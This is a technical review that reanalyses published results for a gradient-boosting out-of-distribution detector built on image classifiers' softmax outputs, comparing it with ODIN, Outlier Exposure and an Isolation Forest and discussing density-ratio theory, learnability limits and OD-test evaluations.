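On Diers and Pigorsch's CIFAR-10 network, ODIN's average AUROC was 0.81, below the baseline's 0.89, whereas Liang and colleagues found that ODIN beat the baseline in every CIFAR-10 test. The temperature may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues used a temperature of 1,000 for all their CIFAR-10 tests, which puts every score from a ten-class network just above 0.1. Diers and Pigorsch do not state their temperature, but their ODIN cut-off for CIFAR-10 was 0.414, so they must have used a far lower one. ODIN could probably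 have achieved an error lower than 0.25.

### How the Isolation Forest works

Each tree of an Isolation Forest takes a random sample of the inlier softmax vectors, picks a random column and a random value between the smallest and largest entries in that column, and splits the sample there. It then splits each part in the same way. A vector in a crowded region needs many splits before it is alone, while an unusual one needs few. The score of a vector $x$ is

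$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits over all the trees and $c(n)$ is the number expected for a random tree built on $n$ points. For a sample of 256 vectors, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A vector that takes 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71.

Diers and Pigorsch again kept the default settings. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*, these are 100 trees, at most 256 vectors per tree and a fixed cut-off at a score of 0.5. Trees stop growing after eight levels, and the algorithm adds an estimate of the remaining depth for any vectors still together.

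The fixed cut-off worked badly for networks with very few or very many classes. On the cats-and-dogs network, the published errors imply that the forest rejected about 911 of the 4,652 inliers, or 20%. On the CIFAR-100 and Cars196 networks, its errors equal, to four decimal places, those of a detector that accepts every input. This is probably because a tree with eight levels can examine at most eight of the 196 entries in a car network's output, so most trees never test the entries that make a vector unusual, and the average path length hardly varies. The forest still ranked the inputs to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.78 on the car network, but no score crossed the cut-off.

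Choosing columns at random has another known drawback. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) shows that how the standard algorithm branches biases its scores, and proposes a modified version that corrects this.

### The averages and where they come from

These are the errors that Diers and Pigorsch report, each an average over six outlier datasets.

| Base network | Baseline | ODIN | Outlier Exposure | Isolation Forest | Gradient boosting |
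|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatsVsDogs | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Cars196 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Diers and Pigorsch describe the drop from ODIN's 0.25 to boosting's 0.14 as a 44% improvement. All of the improvement comes from Cars196 and Cassava. Over the other three networks, boosting averages 0.17, compared with 0.16 for both the baseline and ODIN, and 0.14 for Outlier Exposure.

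AUROC does not depend on a cut-off. It averages 0.92 for boosting, 0.85 for the baseline and 0.82 for ODIN, but most of boosting's advantage over the baseline comes from a single network, Cars196, where boosting reached 0.99 and the baseline 0.66. Over the other four networks, boosting averages 0.907 and the baseline 0.897. Boosting beat the baseline in 18 of those 24 pairings, so this small gain is fairly consistent. It had the highest AUROC of the five methods in only five of the 24, about as many as expected if all five were equally good. Diers and Pigorsch give one figure per pairing and no spread over repeated runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

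On Cassava, boosting had an error of 0.12 and the baseline 0.57, but their AUROCs were similar, at 0.88 and 0.85. The two methods ranked the pictures about equally well, so most of the difference in error must come from the cut-offs.

### What the error measures

The calculations from here to the end of the next part are a reanalysis of the published figures. Diers and Pigorsch do not report these calculations.

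They describe the error as the share of outliers that a method mistakes for inliers. Their figures match a different quantity, the share of all test pictures, inliers and outliers together, that the method gets wrong. Take the baseline on the CIFAR-10 network, with cats and dogs as outliers. It refuses 5% of the 10,000 inliers and accepts 77.04% of the 4,652 outliers, so the pooled error is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10{,}000 + 0.7704 \times 4{,}652}{10{,}000 + 4{,}652} = \frac{500 + 3{,}584}{14{,}652} = 0.2787$$

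which is exactly the figure they print. The share of outliers accepted would have been 0.7704.

A pooled error depends on how many pictures each dataset contains. Cassava has only 1,885 test inliers and is tested against up to 10,000 outliers, so a detector that refused every picture would have a low pooled error, because it would be wrong only about the inliers.

| Outliers for the Cassava network | Number | Error if everything is refused |
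|---|---|---|
| CatsVsDogs | 4,652 | 1,885 / 6,537 = 0.288 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 1,885 / 7,525 = 0.250 |
| Cars196 | 8,041 | 1,885 / 9,926 = 0.190 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 10,000 each | 1,885 / 11,885 = 0.159 each |

A useless detector that lets nothing pass would have an average error of 0.20 over the six datasets. This is lower than the error of the baseline, ODIN, Outlier Exposure and the Isolation Forest, and higher only than that of boosting. Raising the baseline's cut-off until nothing passed would reduce its error from 0.57 to 0.20, about four fifths of the distance to boosting's 0.12, so the best cut-off would reduce the error by at least that much.

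On the Cars196 network, accepting every input gives an average error of 0.44. The four competing methods scored between 0.43 and 0.45, which is practically no improvement.

### Cut-offs, training ratios and an equal-weight error

The baseline, ODIN and Outlier Exposure used cut-offs that let 95% of inliers through, regardless of the number of outliers. The booster had no such restriction, so an uncorrected ratio of outliers to inliers in its training table would have made it more likely to reject inputs on networks with small validation sets. If the table included all the validation pictures of food, the ratio would be 9.3 to 1 for Cars196 and 8.0 to 1 for Cassava, but only 3.3 to 1 for CatsVsDogs and 1.5 to 1 for the two CIFAR networks. Boosting had lower error than the other methods only on Cars196 and Cassava, the two networks with the highest ratios, and Cassava's test sets also contained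 more outliers than inliers.

Whether this explains the gain depends on how many inliers the booster rejected. Diers and Pigorsch do not report that number, but their error totals set an upper limit on it. The same booster classified the same inliers in all six pairings of a network, so if its cut-off stayed fixed, the number of inliers it rejected cannot exceed the smallest of the six error totals.

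The booster's smallest error total on Cars196 was 336, with cassava leaves as outliers, so it refused at most 4.2% of the 8,041 car pictures, while its rivals refused 5%. It still accepted at most 15% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 98% for the baseline. If the two methods ranked pictures equally well, no choice of cut-off or training ratio could produce that difference, so the gain on Cars196 is real.

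For Cassava, the smallest total is 894, so the booster may have refused up to 47% of the inliers. Much of its low error there could come from refusing leaves it should have accepted.

A fairer summary gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight whatever the size of the datasets. Liang and colleagues use such a measure:

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of inliers refused}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{share of outliers accepted})$$

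A detector that refuses every input scores 0.5, as does one that accepts every input. The table applies the formula to the published figures. It gives a range for boosting because the number of inliers boosting refused is known only within limits. It omits the Isolation Forest because that method's fixed cut-off did not keep refusals at 5%.

| Base network | Baseline | ODIN | Outlier Exposure | Gradient boosting |
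|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatsVsDogs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.24–0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Cars196 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Cassava | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.08–0.25 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.14–0.19 |

Boosting still has the best average because of its result on the Cars196 network. Without that network, its average is between 0.16 and 0.22, and ODIN's is 0.19. On Cassava, boosting still beats the baseline but may not beat ODIN.

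The published false acceptance figures are not comparable across methods, so they cannot settle the matter. Diers and Pigorsch give an average of 0.25 for boosting and between 0.44 and 0.56 for the other methods, but the booster's figures are inconsistent with its error counts. On the cats-and-dogs network, it made 156 errors in total when cassava leaves were the outliers, so it rejected at most 3.4% of the inliers. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it made 1,748 errors, so it accepted at most 17.5% of them. A stricter cut-off that rejected 5% of inliers could only lower that share, yet the published false acceptance is 33.6%. Perhaps the calculation treated outliers as the positive class for the booster and inliers as the positive class for the other methods.

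### Successes and failures on unseen outliers

Cars196 is the clearest case of a booster learning from food images to recognise other outliers. None of the six other outlier sets looks much like food, yet all the AUROCs exceed 0.97: 0.997 for cats and dogs, 0.997 for house numbers, 0.995 for cassava leaves, 0.992 for CIFAR-100, 0.982 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for textures.

The booster failed most clearly on the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.84 for the baseline, although it received the whole softmax vector and the baseline only the largest entry. At its own cut-off, the booster accepted at least 84% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on food pictures evidently led it to discount or misuse information that the baseline used successfully. CIFAR-10 pictures are near outliers for this network because both collections consist of small pictures of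 everyday objects and animals, while food is a far outlier for both. The pairing is hard for other methods too. Using a different network, Liang and colleagues found that ODIN reduced false acceptance only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

The booster sometimes failed even on outliers far from the inliers. On house numbers, which are far outliers for the CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC was 0.72. This was about the same as the baseline's 0.71 and well below the 0.81 of Outlier Exposure, which was trained on the same food pictures as the booster.

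With Cars196 as the outliers for the CIFAR-10 network, boosting had an AUROC of 0.74 and the Isolation Forest 0.94. This should not count as another failure for boosting, because cars are one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. If an outlier is a picture of an unknown class, most of these pictures are not outliers, and the network is right to label them "automobile". The Isolation Forest was good at telling two sources of car pictures apart, not at detecting unknown classes. One obvious difference between the sources is resolution, since CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the experiment used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels throughout.

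Cats and dogs are also CIFAR-10 classes, so two of the CIFAR-10 network's six outlier datasets are unsuitable. Without them, boosting has the highest average AUROC, at 0.967, compared with 0.963 for both Outlier Exposure and the Isolation Forest and 0.952 for the baseline. The overlap also affects the cats-and-dogs network, because a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures it should reject show cats or dogs. All five methods had their lowest AUROC for that network on CIFAR-10.

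### The explanations that Diers and Pigorsch offer

Diers and Pigorsch support their explanation of why food pictures work as a training set with a plot of the CIFAR-10 network's softmax vectors. They made the plot with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. The ten classes form separate clusters, and the food pictures and house numbers lie between the clusters in much the same places. Diers and Pigorsch argue that the booster learns to tell the clusters from the region between them, where unseen outliers also fall.

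The clusters in the plot are believable, since Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the method recovers well-separated clusters. But the plot cannot establish how far outliers lie from the clusters or from one another. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that we cannot always infer from the output how strongly the data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. The method cannot draw one point substantially far from all the others, however far away it really is, and in practice it often places distant outliers inside the clusters. Food and house numbers could therefore share a region of the plot but be well apart in the ten dimensions that the booster uses. Diers and Pigorsch acknowledge part of this, noting that t-SNE does not preserve the global layout and that points that coincide in the plot need not coincide in the full space.

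Even if the plot is accurate, it explains little of the booster's advantage. A softmax vector between the class clusters usually divides its probability among several classes, so its largest entry is low and the baseline would detect it too. On this pairing, the booster ranked house numbers only slightly better than the baseline did, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.94. At its own cut-off, the booster did worse, accepting at least 31% of them while the baseline accepted 13%.

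A second explanation, suggested by Diers and Pigorsch, is that existing methods struggle where classification itself is hard, as with Cassava and Cars196, and that this leaves room for boosting to improve on them. The first claim has some independent support. Liang and colleagues found that the images to which a detector assigns the least confidence are also the ones the network misclassifies most often. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 98.5% on the 80% of inliers with the highest scores and around 82% on the rest.

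But difficulty does not predict where boosting helps. The Cassava and CIFAR-100 networks have almost the same classification error, 14% and 15%, yet boosting reduced the baseline's detection error from 0.57 to 0.12 on Cassava and raised it from 0.25 to 0.27 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC gains were similar, at 0.02 on Cassava and less than 0.01 on CIFAR-100, so the contrast in detection error is mainly another effect of cut-offs and dataset sizes. Cars196 is therefore the only difficult dataset on which boosting clearly ranked the outliers better, and one network is too few to establish a pattern.

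Their third suggestion, that using the whole softmax vector helps, fits the Cars196 results well. The baseline's AUROC was 0.66, while the Isolation Forest, which used the whole vector but did not train on outliers, reached 0.78. The booster, which used the whole vector and trained on labelled food images as outliers, reached 0.99. The smaller entries of a car network's output therefore contain considerable information about unfamiliar inputs, and the food examples were enough for the booster to learn to use it. On CIFAR-100, the Isolation Forest did much worse than the baseline, with an average AUROC of 0.71 against 0.86, and the booster reached only 0.87 even with the food labels.

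## What the detector estimates and what softmax outputs cannot show it

The car booster, trained with only food pictures as outliers, also learned to detect cats, leaves and house numbers as unfamiliar. The CIFAR-100 booster, trained with the same outliers, was worse than the baseline at separating CIFAR-10 pictures from familiar ones. What either booster could learn was limited because the best detector for one source of outliers may be a bad one for another, and because the softmax vector leaves out much of what the base network computes.

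### The best possible two-class detector

Suppose that a detector receives the whole input $x$, has unlimited training data and can represent any function. Let $f_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the inliers and the training outliers, which express how common inputs like $x$ are in each group. Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers in the training table. If the detector gives $x$ a probability $q$ of being an inlier, then $x$ contributes this much to the expected log loss:

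$$-(1-\pi)\,f_{\text{in}}(x)\log q \;-\; \pi\,f_{\text{out}}(x)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the lowest point:

$$q(x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,f_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the true probability that $x$ is an inlier. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $f_{\text{out}}(x)$ turns it into

$$q(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + \pi/(1-\pi)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)}{f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

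The probability $q$ rises with the density ratio $r$ for any value of $\pi$, so the ideal detector ranks inputs by $r$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to show that several detectors with quite different training objectives would rank inputs the same way under ideal conditions.

No ranking does better against these particular outliers than the density ratio $r$. A detector that has to accept 95% of inliers lets the fewest outliers through if it accepts inputs in decreasing order of $r$, starting with those that have the most inliers per outlier, and stops at 95%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the same holds for any acceptance rate, so $r$ also gives the highest possible AUROC.

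### How the training outliers set the ranking

The density ratio has the training outliers in its denominator, so different outliers give a different ranking. For example, suppose that each input is a single number and the inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the training outliers follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2, then

$$\log r(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} = 2 - 2x$$

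This detector gives lower numbers higher familiarity scores. An input of −5 therefore scores higher than an input of 0, although inliers near −5 almost never occur. This ranking is the best possible for detecting the training outliers, but nearly the worst for detecting outliers centred on −2.

| Training outliers | Inputs ranked most familiar | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
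|---|---|---|---|
| centred on 2 | the lowest | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| centred on −2 | the highest | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| half around 2, half around −2 | those nearest 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| uniform noise | those nearest 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Varied training outliers protect against the worst failure, at a cost of 0.06 in AUROC on each source.

When the outliers are uniform noise, $f_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so the ratio ranks inputs by inlier density alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a detector trained against noise is therefore equivalent to one that models only the inliers and flags improbable inputs. Li and colleagues use the same pair of distributions to show that a more accurate model of the inliers can be a worse detector. A normal distribution with mean 0 fits the inliers perfectly and detects the outliers around 2 with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving its mean towards minus infinity ruins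 the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.92.

Detection on real images also depends on the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR pictures from photographs in OpenImages, a large and varied collection, and compared them with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The figures are false acceptance rates when 95% of CIFAR pictures are accepted.

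| Inliers | Detector | New OpenImages pictures | House numbers | The other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum softmax | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained on OpenImages | 0.0% | 6.2% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum softmax | 80.8% | 75.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | trained on OpenImages | 0.0% | 14.3% | 96.5% |

The trained detectors were almost perfect on their own source of outliers and good on house numbers, but worse than the baseline on near outliers. The 96.5% is slightly worse than guessing. These networks received the pictures directly, so the softmax did not cause the failure. Averaged over all seven unseen sets for CIFAR-10, the trained detector falsely accepted 23.5% of outliers, against 53.0% for the baseline. That average looks better than it should because two of the seven sets were artificial noise, which the trained detector never accepted.

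### Inputs that share a softmax vector

The derivation also holds for a detector that receives only the softmax vector $s$, where the ideal score is the ratio $q_{\text{in}}(s)/q_{\text{out}}(s)$. All inputs that produce the same vector get the same score, however different they are. Take a network that sorts pictures into cars and trucks, and suppose it gives these outputs:

| Picture | Group | Probability of "car" | Probability of "truck" |
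|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary truck | inlier | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| dog | outlier | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| pickup | inlier | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| chair | outlier | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A cut-off of 0.7 on the maximum softmax probability accepts the truck and the dog and refuses the pickup and the chair, which makes two mistakes. A second-stage classifier has to treat the dog like the truck and the chair like the pickup, so it would still make two mistakes if it accepted all four or refused all four. If nine in ten pictures with the first vector are trucks, the classifier's best estimate is a 0.9 probability of "inlier" for every picture with that vector, and more trees or training data cannot improve on that.

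Softmax vectors from familiar and unfamiliar inputs are seldom identical, but their distributions can overlap almost completely. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then gave it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on dogs was distributed almost exactly as it was on trucks. With only two classes, confidence and label together determine the whole vector, so a booster would have had almost no information to separate those dogs from trucks. Ambiguous inliers cause the same problem. Uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to separate ImageNet photographs with several labelled objects from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of unknown classes.

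The overlap is also a security weakness. An attacker who can construct an input with an ordinary, confident softmax vector can get it past any useful detector that relies on that vector alone, because the detector has to accept the many inliers with the same vector. The attacker does not need to know how the second stage works or which outliers it was trained on. Retraining the booster to reject such inputs would make it reject those inliers too. A defence needs other information, such as the network's internal features, the input itself or a record of where the input came from. An attacker may be able to imitate some of this information too, but would have more to match.

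### What the last layers discard

The overall level of the logits is part of the information that the softmax removes. This level can itself be used as a detection score, usually computed as $\log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$ and called "energy". The score is about 10 for the logits (10, 2, 2) and about 8 for (8, 0, 0), although both give the same softmax vector.

How much this matters depends on how the logits of outliers differ from those of inliers. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that inliers tend to have a higher largest logit, while outliers tend to have higher logits for the remaining classes. The gap between the largest logit and the rest is therefore usually wider for inliers. Softmax preserves information about these gaps, so a booster can still use them, though the resulting difference in probabilities may be small. For example, an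 outlier with logits (8, 3, 3) gets a top-class probability of 0.987, and an inlier with logits (10, 2, 2) gets 0.999. A server that rounds probabilities to one decimal place would return 1.0 for both.

Restoring the overall level of the logits doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three outlier sets, and the maximum softmax probability had an average false acceptance rate of 66.5%. Scores that use the logits directly still had average rates above 60%.

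The network's last layer, just before the softmax, loses more information because it computes each logit as a weighted sum of the network's features. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features, so with ten classes the features can change in at least 2,038 independent directions without affecting any logit. An image of a dog could differ from every image of a truck in one of those directions and still produce the same logits as a truck.

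Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this loss is particularly severe when all the training pictures share one visual setting, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite images. Training does not reward the network for representing what the classes have in common, so it compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes. They prove that if outliers resemble inliers within those directions, confidence and energy scores have nearly the same distribution for both. In 38 of 40 data splits across eight such datasets, outliers had a larger share of their feature activity outside the class directions than inliers did. The features therefore contained some evidence of unfamiliarity, but in directions that have little effect on the last layer's output.

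A narrow training set doesn't rule out a good second-stage classifier. Cars196 images also share one visual setting, yet the booster separated outliers from them almost perfectly using only the softmax vector. The outliers must therefore have differed from cars in directions that the last layer uses.

The features themselves may also lack the relevant information. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, since its training never required it to tell them apart. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.54. Rozumnyi and colleagues studied eight models that match pictures to text. For four of them, the best detector was the only one that compared individual patches of the picture as well as the summary of the whole, which suggests that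 the summary omits some local evidence.

### The argument that detectors ask the wrong question

Li and colleagues object that neither softmax outputs nor feature-based scores give the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Softmax outputs reflect uncertainty about the label, while feature-based scores measure whether the input's representation is unusual. Li and colleagues therefore argue that better scores, larger networks and more data cannot remove the error. For example, uncertainty about the network's weights shrinks as inlier data accumulate, even though outliers do not become any rarer.

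To estimate how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled inliers and outliers and tested it on new examples from the same sources. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate the groups better. A second result is more relevant to a second-stage classifier. Selecting the most useful feature directions for a known outlier set raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by over 0.10 on average, but directions selected for one set made detection worse on others. The one-dimensional example has the same pattern.

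Li and colleagues also tried giving the classifier an extra "anything else" class. They trained it on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unfamiliar, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They accept that an extra class is the most natural way to pose the right question if its examples represent the outliers that will arise in use, but they consider that condition unrealistic in many applications.

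Their evidence from text is weaker. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. But SNLI has the same three labels as the model's training data. If an outlier is an input from an unknown class, these pairs are inliers with a different style, and the model is right to accept them.

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity usually tracks the right one. Lee and Kang tested a score based on distances between an input's features and the class averages, using no outliers and no tuned constants. Its average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks was 0.891. A linear detector trained on the features, with labelled outliers from other datasets, reached 0.917 on outlier datasets it had not seen in training. Ordinary classifiers evidently retain information about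 unfamiliarity that carries over between datasets. This argument is weaker for CIFAR-100 networks, where the distance score averaged 0.808 and the detector trained on labelled outliers reached 0.747.

A second-stage classifier trained with labelled outliers estimates the probability that an input is an outlier, at least for outliers like those in its training table. *Decodable but Not Detectable* measured what the labels can add, using signals from a network's response to having parts of it switched off. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with outlier labels had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to inliers alone matched it. The labels came from the same kind of outliers as the test, so these results show that the signals contained enough information to separate those outliers from inliers. They do not show that a detector would find this information for outliers from a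 new source.

Retraining the base network can reduce this loss of information, though the booster was meant to avoid retraining. Yang and colleagues added a training objective that makes the network preserve features unrelated to its classes, using a large pretrained model as a guide. This reduced false acceptance of far outliers by 11 to 13 percentage points for three distance-based detectors. Detection using the guide model's own features was still incomplete, accepting only 1.1% of outliers from other visual settings but 81.2% of unknown classes from the same setting.

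Li and colleagues are therefore right that no score computed from a classifier is a general test of unfamiliarity. But the results on ImageNet suggest that such scores work fairly well when the outliers differ from the inliers in ways the network already represents.

### What learnability theory guarantees

Learnability theory concerns whether any method could succeed, given enough data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a learner trained only on inliers. Detection counts as learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, for every combination of inliers and outliers under consideration. They prove that no learner can achieve this if every combination is allowed.

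One obstacle is overlap. In the example with inliers around 0 and outliers around 2, the cut-off with the fewest errors is

$$x = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is now the share of outliers in service. It is 1 if half the inputs are outliers and 3.3 if only 1% are. A sample of inliers contains no information about $\pi$, so no rule learned from it can be close to the best in both cases. For a fixed, finite collection of inlier distributions, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal for the inliers and for all the outlier distributions at once.

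Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain unlearnable even when inliers and outliers never overlap. Suppose that inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 except for one unknown gap, and that all the outliers lie in the gap. If the gap can be arbitrarily narrow, no finite sample is enough to locate it. A rule that accepts points between known inliers may accept every outlier, while a rule that rejects those points also rejects most new inliers.

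Further assumptions make the problem solvable. The last column of the table shows whether one sample size is enough for all the allowed distributions.

| Assumption about inliers and outliers | Learnable? | One sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | not in general | no |
| A known minimum distance between them | yes | if the inliers lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and one group has a density of known smoothness | yes | if the inliers lie in a region of known size |
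| No overlap, and the inliers have a density on a convex region | yes | no |

If every outlier is more than a distance $\tau$ from every inlier, a simple method for the second row is to accept any input within $\tau$ of a known inlier. This detector never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer inliers as the sample grows. The method covers far outliers. Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether near outliers can be detected, and Garov and Chaudhuri's smoothness result partly answers it.

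These assumptions have to hold for whatever the detector receives. The last column is not a problem for softmax vectors, because they always lie in a region of known size. The minimum distance is a problem, because two very different pictures, such as a dog and a truck, are at distance zero if they have the same softmax vector.

Both theories exclude labelled outliers from training, so they don't describe the booster directly. If the outliers in deployment come from the same distribution as the training outliers, the task is ordinary two-class learning, and the usual guarantees apply. The obstacles remain for other outliers. For example, a booster trained with food pictures as outliers can't learn from them where an unknown gap lies unless some of the pictures fall in it.

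Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee a result better than chance without assumptions about which outliers matter. For any fixed detector, the outliers could all be inputs that it ranks as more familiar than most inliers, which would put its AUROC below 0.5. A claim that a booster trained on food will recognise other outliers therefore needs evidence about the outliers it is likely to receive.

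## Three-dataset tests of learned detectors

Testing a detector on outliers from a dataset not used in its training can provide such evidence. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, objected that earlier work often used only two datasets. Researchers trained a detector to separate inliers in one dataset from outliers in the other, then tested it on new pictures from the same two datasets.

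Because that test uses new pictures, a detector can't pass it by memorising its training pictures, but it can pass by learning the difference between the two datasets. Suppose the inliers are colour pictures from CIFAR-10 and the outliers are black-and-white handwritten digits from MNIST. A rule that rejects every picture without colour will do very well on new pictures from both datasets, but it will accept a colour photograph of a mushroom.

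In a same-dataset test, the test outliers are new pictures from the dataset that supplied the training outliers. In a held-out-dataset test, they come from a dataset not used in training. Inflation is the same-dataset score minus the held-out-dataset score. Lee and Kang measured it directly in 2026.

### The OD-test procedure

Shafaei and colleagues called their held-out-dataset procedure OD-test. Each run uses three datasets, for example CIFAR-10 as the inliers, MNIST as the training outliers and CIFAR-100 as the unseen outliers. The project's code page, *OD test* (2019), divides CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test pictures. The run then has three steps:

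1. Train the base network, or whatever other model the method needs, on the CIFAR-10 training pictures.
2. Fit a rule that accepts or refuses inputs, using the CIFAR-10 validation pictures as inliers and MNIST as outliers.
3. Keep the rule fixed and measure its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures mixed with CIFAR-100 pictures.

Other datasets then take the place of CIFAR-100 and of MNIST, so a method's average does not depend on one lucky choice of outliers.

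The study used nine datasets, two of them random noise. Six could serve as inliers, which would give 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of inliers and outliers, but Shafaei and colleagues used only the 46 they considered compatible. The missing two are presumably CIFAR-10 with STL10 and the reverse, since those collections share nine of their ten classes. That leaves four inlier datasets with eight possible outlier datasets each and two with seven. Choosing one outlier dataset for training and a different one for testing gives

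$$4 \times 8 \times 7 + 2 \times 7 \times 6 = 308$$

triples, which matches the published number. With 34 variants of the methods, there were 10,472 runs in all.

Each test contains equal numbers of inliers and outliers, so accuracy is the average of the share of inliers accepted and the share of outliers rejected. It equals $1 - P_e$, where $P_e$ is the equal-weight error used earlier for the 2021 experiment. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

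### From near perfect to 68%

The most flexible detector in the study was an entire image network, either VGG-16 or ResNet-50, trained directly on the pictures to separate inliers from training outliers. It was nearly perfect on the pair of datasets used in training, typically after a few passes through the data. On a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with either network.

The inliers are the same in both tests, so the fall must come almost entirely from the outliers. If the detector still accepted nearly every inlier, an accuracy of 68% means that it refused only about 36% of the unseen outliers:

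$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.00) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.36) = 0.68$$

It therefore let through nearly two thirds of them, although it had caught almost every outlier of the kind it was trained on.

Shafaei and colleagues found that the methods with the most freedom to fit the training outliers generally lost the most accuracy. They relate this to the bias–variance trade-off. A flexible model can fit one pair of datasets more closely, but what it learns depends more on that pair. A same-dataset test can therefore both exaggerate a method's accuracy and favour the wrong method.

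No method did well on the larger, more varied pictures, where average accuracies ranged from 60% to 78% and ODIN was the best. Methods that compared a picture's pixels with those of its nearest training pictures were competitive on small grey images but were close to guessing on larger photographs. The number of classes also mattered. Most methods were much less accurate when the inliers came from CIFAR-100 than when they came from CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of pictures, all the same size.

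### ScoreSVM, the booster's closest relative

One method, ScoreSVM, trains a support vector machine (SVM) on the frozen network's logits. Like the booster, it learns from labelled outliers and needs only one forward pass of the base network. Shafaei and colleagues describe it as an additional layer, which suggests a linear SVM. Such a model has one weight per logit and an offset,

$$f(z) = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_K z_K + b$$

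and accepts an input if $f(z)$ is positive. With $y_i = 1$ for an inlier and $-1$ for an outlier, the standard way to fit it to $m$ examples is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i f(z_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small, and Shafaei and colleagues set its strength to $1/m$.

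A linear SVM can't reproduce a threshold on the maximum softmax probability, although ScoreSVM has been called a natural generalisation of one. Suppose a three-class network gives confident inliers the logits (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). A linear rule that accepts all three must also accept their average, (3, 3, 3), because its score there is the average of three positive scores. Softmax turns (3, 3, 3) into a probability of one third for each class, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject it. Boosted trees can score the middle of the space differently from the corners, so a poor result for ScoreSVM would not show that boosting must fail too.

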